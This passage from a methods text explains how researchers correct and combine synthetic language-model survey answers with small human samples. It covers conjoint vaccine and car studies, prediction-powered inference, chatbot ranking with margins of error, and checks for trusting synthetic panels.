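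| Training data | Bradley-Terry score | Plackett-Luce score | Chance of first place under Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected panel | 0.384 | 0.375 | 28% |
| PRISM's US sample | 0.102 | 0.113 | 21% |
| All raters, weighted | 0.017 | 0.071 | 21% |
| All raters | −0.070 | 0.026 | 20% |
| None | −0.432 | −0.584 | 11% |

A Mallows model had the same central order, as did all 1,000 random resamples of the rankings. Even so, individual rankings varied widely. The reported φ of 0.219 would put the central order in about 40% of the rankings if φ had the meaning given earlier. The modest win rates rule this out, since the chatbot trained on the selected panel won only 61.5% of its comparisons. The number fits the results if it is an exponent, making φ = e^(−0.219), or about 0.80. The central order then has a probability of 2.3%, compared with 0.8% for random rankings.

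With 15,000 rankings, even a weak tendency gives the same central order in every resample. The resampling also treated the five rankings of each question as independent, which overstates the certainty. When the researchers resampled whole questions instead, weighting the raters still won 52.0% of the time in the closest comparison they report, with an interval of 50.6 to 53.4%.

GPT-5.2's five rankings for the same question agreed closely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.78, so most of the variation came from differences between questions. The spread of the Mallows model therefore mainly describes how often a different chatbot gave the best reply, whereas in a survey of people it describes how much they disagree.

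The stable order is evidence about how GPT-5.2 applies the 75 principles. People supplied both the principles and the training ratings, but the study did not test whether they would prefer the same replies. Fitting more ranking models cannot test this, because every model uses the same judge's rankings.

Sana and colleagues checked for two known biases, position and length. The share of first places ranged from 17.9 to 22.4% across the five positions, close to the expected 20%, and the longer of two replies won 53.7% of the time. Neither bias is large enough to explain the main result. But if GPT-5.2 favored a tone that most people dislike, none of these checks would detect it, because the bias would affect every repeat and every resample.

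## Conjoint surveys: combining synthetic choices with human ones

Comparing a language model's answers with a small sample of human ones can reveal a bias that all the model's answers share, which repeating the question to the model cannot do. Statisticians have developed ways to combine a few human answers with many cheap synthetic ones. Some of this work concerns conjoint surveys, in which people choose among products described by their features.

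### How a conjoint survey works

In July 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the United States, 1,971 US adults took a conjoint survey about vaccines. Each person saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and, for each pair, chose one vaccine or neither. The vaccines differed in seven features, including efficacy (50, 70 or 90%), years of protection, side effects, country of origin and endorsement.

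The analysis gives every feature a value and adds up a product's values to get its score, s. The multinomial logit model then gives the probability that a person chooses product j from k products:

P(product j) = exp(sⱼ)/(1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)).

The 1 is exp(0), the weight for choosing nothing, which has a score of 0. This formula is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, with exp(s) as the weight. In a full ranking, respondents would go on to choose from the remaining options, but in a conjoint survey they pick only their favorite.

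Suppose 90% efficacy is worth 1.0 more than 50%, five years of protection is worth 0.5 more than one year, and US origin is worth 0.6 more than Chinese origin. A Chinese vaccine with 90% efficacy and one year of protection scores 1.0, and a US vaccine with 50% efficacy and five years of protection scores 1.1. People would choose the Chinese vaccine 40% of the time, the US vaccine 45% and neither 15%. The same values also predict choices among vaccines not in the survey. As with the sushi scores, the disagreement between people comes from the formula.

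### Why pooling the answers fails

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, tried to estimate these values with fewer human answers. They asked four versions of GPT to choose vaccines "like a random person", with prompts ranging from a plain question to a feature-by-feature comparison. They also tried a prompt with ten real choices as examples and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 50 real choices, which made ten combinations in all.

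The study left out respondents who chose no vaccine, because many public chatbots will not reject vaccination. The results therefore do not cover the people most reluctant to be vaccinated.

Simply adding synthetic choices to the human ones and fitting the logit model to the combined data doesn't work. Wang and colleagues show why using a survey with a single product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model's answer is "buy" 90% of the time, and a person's answer matches the model's with probability 80%, whichever answer the model gives. People then buy the product 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Combining 100 human answers with 1,000 synthetic ones gives an estimate of (74 + 900)/1,100, or 89%. Collecting ten times as many of both narrows the confidence interval but leaves the estimate at 89%.

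### Translating synthetic choices into human ones

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, the AI-augmented estimator, has three parts:

1. The language model answers the same questions as a small sample of people. A statistical model learns from these pairs how likely a person is to choose each option, given the products' features and the language model's choice.
2. The language model answers many more questions that no person has answered. The statistical model turns each of its choices into probabilities of the human choices.
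3. The researcher fits the logit model to these probabilities as if they were fractions of real answers.

If gᵢⱼ is the probability that a person would choose option j in question i, the last part finds the feature values that maximize

Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the logit model's probability for the same choice.

In the example with one product, 80% of people in the human sample buy when the language model buys, and 20% buy when it does not. The method therefore counts each synthetic purchase as 0.8 of a purchase and each refusal as 0.2. A thousand synthetic answers then give 900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 740 purchases, or 74%, which is correct. The language model does not have to be right, and one that always gave the opposite answer to people would be as useful as one that always agreed with them.

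Wang and colleagues proved that, as both samples grow, the estimates approach the values a logit model would have if it were fitted to the whole population. The proof assumes that the statistical model in the first part has the right form. They used a small neural network and reported that other methods led to the same conclusions.

### Results for vaccines and sports cars

The second test used a survey in which 200 people each made ten choices among three sports cars. The cars differed in type, seats, transmission, roof and price. For both surveys, the researchers compared the estimated feature values with those from the full human data and calculated the average percentage error. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to or removed from this error, compared with using 100 human choices alone. A minus sign means a more accurate estimate.

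| Survey and language model | Synthetic only | Pooled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, oldest GPT-3.5, plain prompt | +1 | −5 | −7 |
| Vaccines, GPT-4o, plain prompt | +22 | +17 | −8 |
| Vaccines, GPT-4o, feature by feature | +27 | +20 | −8 |
| Vaccines, GPT-4o, fine-tuned | +12 | +8 | −10 |
| Cars, GPT-4o, plain prompt | +454 | +263 | −9 |
| Cars, GPT-4o, fine-tuned | +234 | +132 | −13 |

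Newer models and more elaborate prompts often made pooling worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models choose too rationally. The correction improved the estimates for all ten combinations in both surveys.

They also calculated what share of human choices the correction saved. If 50 human choices plus synthetic ones are as accurate as 250 human choices alone, the saving is 80%.

| Human choices used | Saving, vaccines, fine-tuned GPT-4o | Saving, vaccines, all combinations | Saving, cars, all combinations |
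|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 72 to 80% | 47 to 60% |
| 100 | 58% | 43 to 58% | 25 to 38% |
| 150 | 50% | 28 to 50% | 18 to 40% |
| 200 | 25% | −4 to 25% | 5 to 20% |

The headline saving of 25 to 80% is the range for the fine-tuned model in the vaccine survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite it for both surveys, but the range for cars was 5 to 60%. With 200 human choices, most of the savings for cars were not statistically significant.

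These percentages also correspond to small numbers of people. Each person in the vaccine survey made five choices. With 50 human choices, from ten people, a saving of 80% is about 200 choices, or 40 people. With 200 human choices, a saving of 25% is about 13 people. The percentage saved falls quickly as the human sample grows, so a survey of several hundred people would probably save little.

### A correction for any average

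A simpler correction works for any survey average, such as the share of people who prefer one product to another. It is known as prediction-powered inference, and Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, explain it for synthetic respondents. The researcher averages the answers of a large synthetic panel, then adds the average difference between human and synthetic answers in a small sample of people:

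estimate = average synthetic answer + average of (human answer − synthetic answer).

Suppose 70% of a large synthetic panel prefers product A. In a sample of 100 people, 60% prefer A, compared with 68% of their synthetic counterparts. The synthetic figure is 8 points higher than the human one, so subtracting 8 points from the panel's 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

If the synthetic answers are poor, this correction can be less precise than the human answers alone. A refined version therefore multiplies every synthetic answer by a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight is the slope of a line that predicts human answers from synthetic ones, limited to that range. With unlimited synthetic answers and the best weight, n people give the same precision as

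n/(1 − r²)

people without synthetic answers. Here r is the correlation, across people, between the human and synthetic answers to the question. The formula holds if the slope does not have to be cut off at 0 or 1.

| Correlation r | 300 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.59 | 460 |
| 0.9 | 1,579 |

The American simulations described earlier had a correlation of about 0.20, and the best German result was 0.59. At 0.20, the synthetic answers are worth 12 extra interviews for every 300.

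Synthetic answers help here only if they track how answers differ from person to person. If a language model gives every persona the population's exact average, its answers do not vary, so the best weight for them is 0 and they add nothing. Personas that predict individuals no better than chance, as in the sushi survey, also add nothing. But a model that rates everything exactly 20 points too high for every person has r = 1, and the correction removes the whole error.

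### Where the conjoint savings come from

The vaccine result seems to contradict this rule. GPT had no information about the respondents, so, as Wang and colleagues note, its choice can be related to a person's choice only through the vaccines' features. Once the analysis includes those features, r should be about 0. When they tried the weighted version of prediction-powered inference on the vaccine survey, it increased the error by 2 to 5 points in every case where the estimates were stable. This increase fits the rule, because estimating a weight that should be 0 only adds noise.

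A follow-up suggests where the savings could come from. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, identify three possible sources:

- The extra questions enlarge the sample of products.
- The language model's output combines the features in a useful way. For example, its reasoning may describe one vaccine as clearly safer, which a statistical model would otherwise need many human choices to learn.
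- The output contains information about people that the features do not.

The last source is not available in the vaccine survey. Lu and colleagues still halved the error there and needed over 75% fewer human answers, although the language model predicted only 54% of the human choices correctly. Their method uses the model's choice and a numerical summary of its reasoning as inputs for predicting the human answer, not as substitutes for it. They proved that, in large samples with randomly chosen human answers, the method does at least as well as human data alone or prediction-powered inference.

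Another likely source of the saving is the statistical model. Estimating 11 feature values from only 50 human choices gives a very noisy result. A small neural network smooths such noise, which could improve the estimate even if the synthetic choices were useless. In the first study, the savings at that sample size were nearly the same for the oldest GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt (74%) and the fine-tuned GPT-4o (80%), which supports this explanation. Repeating the analysis with randomly shuffled synthetic choices would show how much of the saving depends on them.

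### Deciding which questions need more people

A survey with many questions can assign more people to those where synthetic answers help least. Ye and Yoganarasimhan measure a question's difficulty by the variance that remains after the best correction:

A = (variance of human answers) × (1 − r²).

The most precise survey for a given budget makes the number of people for each question proportional to

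√(wA/c),

where w is the question's importance and c is the cost of an answer.

Suppose two equally important yes-or-no questions each divide people evenly, so each has a variance of 0.25. If r is 0.8 for one and 0 for the other, the difficulties are 0.09 and 0.25, and their square roots are 0.3 and 0.5. Out of 800 people, 300 should answer the easier question and 500 the harder one. This split reduces the total squared error by only 6% compared with 400 people for each.

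The difficulties are unknown before the survey, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past questions to predict difficulty from a question's wording. They tested it on GPT-4o's simulations of about 2,000 Americans and on a 2024 US election survey with synthetic answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The squared error was 11.4% lower in the first test and 10.5% lower in the second than in a human-only survey that divided people equally among the questions. A company could therefore collect about a tenth fewer human answers for the same accuracy.

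Most of the gain came from the allocation. When every question was assigned the same number of people, the synthetic answers reduced the error by only 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second, about what correlations of 0.19 and 0.12 would give. The best weight was 0 for 26 of the 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of the 133 in the second. For those questions, A is the variance of the human answers, so part of the gain comes from assigning more people to questions they disagree on, which does not require a language model.

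The same approach extends to the feature values in a conjoint survey. A matrix describes the uncertainty about all the values together, and the researcher reduces it to a single number before applying the square-root rule.

### Ranks with a margin of error

Corrected averages can also produce a ranking. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) ranks chatbots using a small set of human choices between replies and a large set of choices by a language model. The method corrects each chatbot's win rate, calculates the joint uncertainty of all the win rates, and gives each chatbot a range of possible ranks. If two of ten chatbots are clearly better than a given one and five are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 5. With large samples, the ranges together contain the true human ranking with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Ranges based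 only on the language model's choices were often inconsistent with human preferences.

Websites that rank chatbots often use earlier results to choose which pair to compare next. This can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking, which depends on how often each pair appears. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, solve this by weighting each human choice by the inverse of the probability that the website would show that pair. A choice between a pair with a 5% chance of appearing counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance. They then add the synthetic choices with a separate weight for each pair, so these choices can count more where they predict human ones well.

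Such rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, gave the top chatbot on its mathematics leaderboard a rank range of 1 to 29. In simulations, Sargent and colleagues reduced the cost of the comparisons by up to 53% without losing precision. They also proved that unless the language model predicts people perfectly, the website must keep showing people some pairs at random.

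### Repeated rounds of synthetic data

A researcher could also fit a ranking model to human choices, use it to generate more choices, add those to the data and refit the model. Repeating this might pull the ranking away from human preferences. Jin and Yu (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation*, show that this doesn't have to happen with the Bradley-Terry model if the original human choices stay in the data.

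The reason is easiest to see for a simple average. Suppose every round adds as many synthetic answers as there were human ones. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the data, the next a third and the next a quarter, so the random error of each batch has less and less influence. The total variance is the original variance multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the researcher instead threw away the old data in every round, the variance would be 11 times the original after ten rounds.

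Jin and Yu proved that the Bradley-Terry scores also remain accurate if there are enough comparisons and the number of rounds does not grow too fast relative to the number of items. But the extra rounds cannot improve the ranking, because the fitted model contains no information about people beyond what is in the original choices. The result does not cover choices from a prompted language model, whose bias would not average out.

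### When to trust, correct or abandon a panel

Tigre and Souto propose three checks, starting with the cheapest, to help a company decide what to do with a synthetic panel.

To check how well the personas overlap with its customers, the company reweights the personas to match them and calculates the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each persona's weight. If 10 of 100 personas have a weight of 9.1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, the effective size is about 12. Tigre and Souto consider more than 10% of the original size adequate and would abandon a panel below 1%.

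The company has several language models answer for the same personas and checks whether the models rank the customer groups in the same order. A rank correlation above 0.8 is a good sign, and one below 0.5 is a reason to stop.

To check calibration, the company calculates the slope of the line that predicts human answers from synthetic ones for each group. The ideal slope is 1, and anything from 0.5 to 1.5 is acceptable. Tigre and Souto give inconsistent advice about slopes outside that range. In one place they advise companies to abandon the panel, and in another they advise them to consider correcting it.

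The slope measures only whether the answers move together. A panel that rates every product 20 points too high has a slope of 1, so a company should also compare the averages before trusting the panel.

The first two checks need no human answers, but they can only rule a panel out. Trusting a panel requires human data for the same kind of question, and the result applies only to that model, prompt and population. Tigre and Souto tested simulated Americans on whether they would buy grocery products at given prices. For the full sample, the slopes were 0.80 to 0.93, and the synthetic purchase rate was 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for people. For high-income customers, the slopes were only 0.21 to 0.28.

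A correction can also improve the overall average while worsening the estimate for a particular group. Tigre and Souto cite work by Krsteski and colleagues in which the weighted correction increased the error for women by 58.5%. A company that makes decisions about particular groups therefore needs enough human answers from each group.

### The people in the human sample

All these corrections need human answers that represent the target population. Suppose 50% of a city's residents and 70% of its students support a bicycle project, and a language model predicts 60% for both groups. A researcher who corrects the panel with a sample of students adds 10 points and gets 70%, which is the support among students. The estimate for the whole city would be right only if the language model's average error were the same for students as for everyone else.

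The human sample must also be separate from any answers used to adjust the language model. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on 50 people's answers and then measures its error on the same 50 people, the error will look too small.

Weighting can help when the human sample has too many people of one kind. Lu and colleagues extend their method to such samples, provided the researcher knows or can estimate how the sample differs from the population.

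Nonresponse is harder to fix. The correction that Tigre and Souto recommend requires a complete list of the people invited, including those who did not answer. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded traits, the decision to respond does not depend on the answer they would have given. When Tigre and Souto hid some answers from a US election survey under this condition, the corrected averages were almost exactly right. When whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, ratings of the political parties were wrong by more than 5 points out of 100, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. The method also covers only averages, so correcting a product ranking for nonresponse would require further work.
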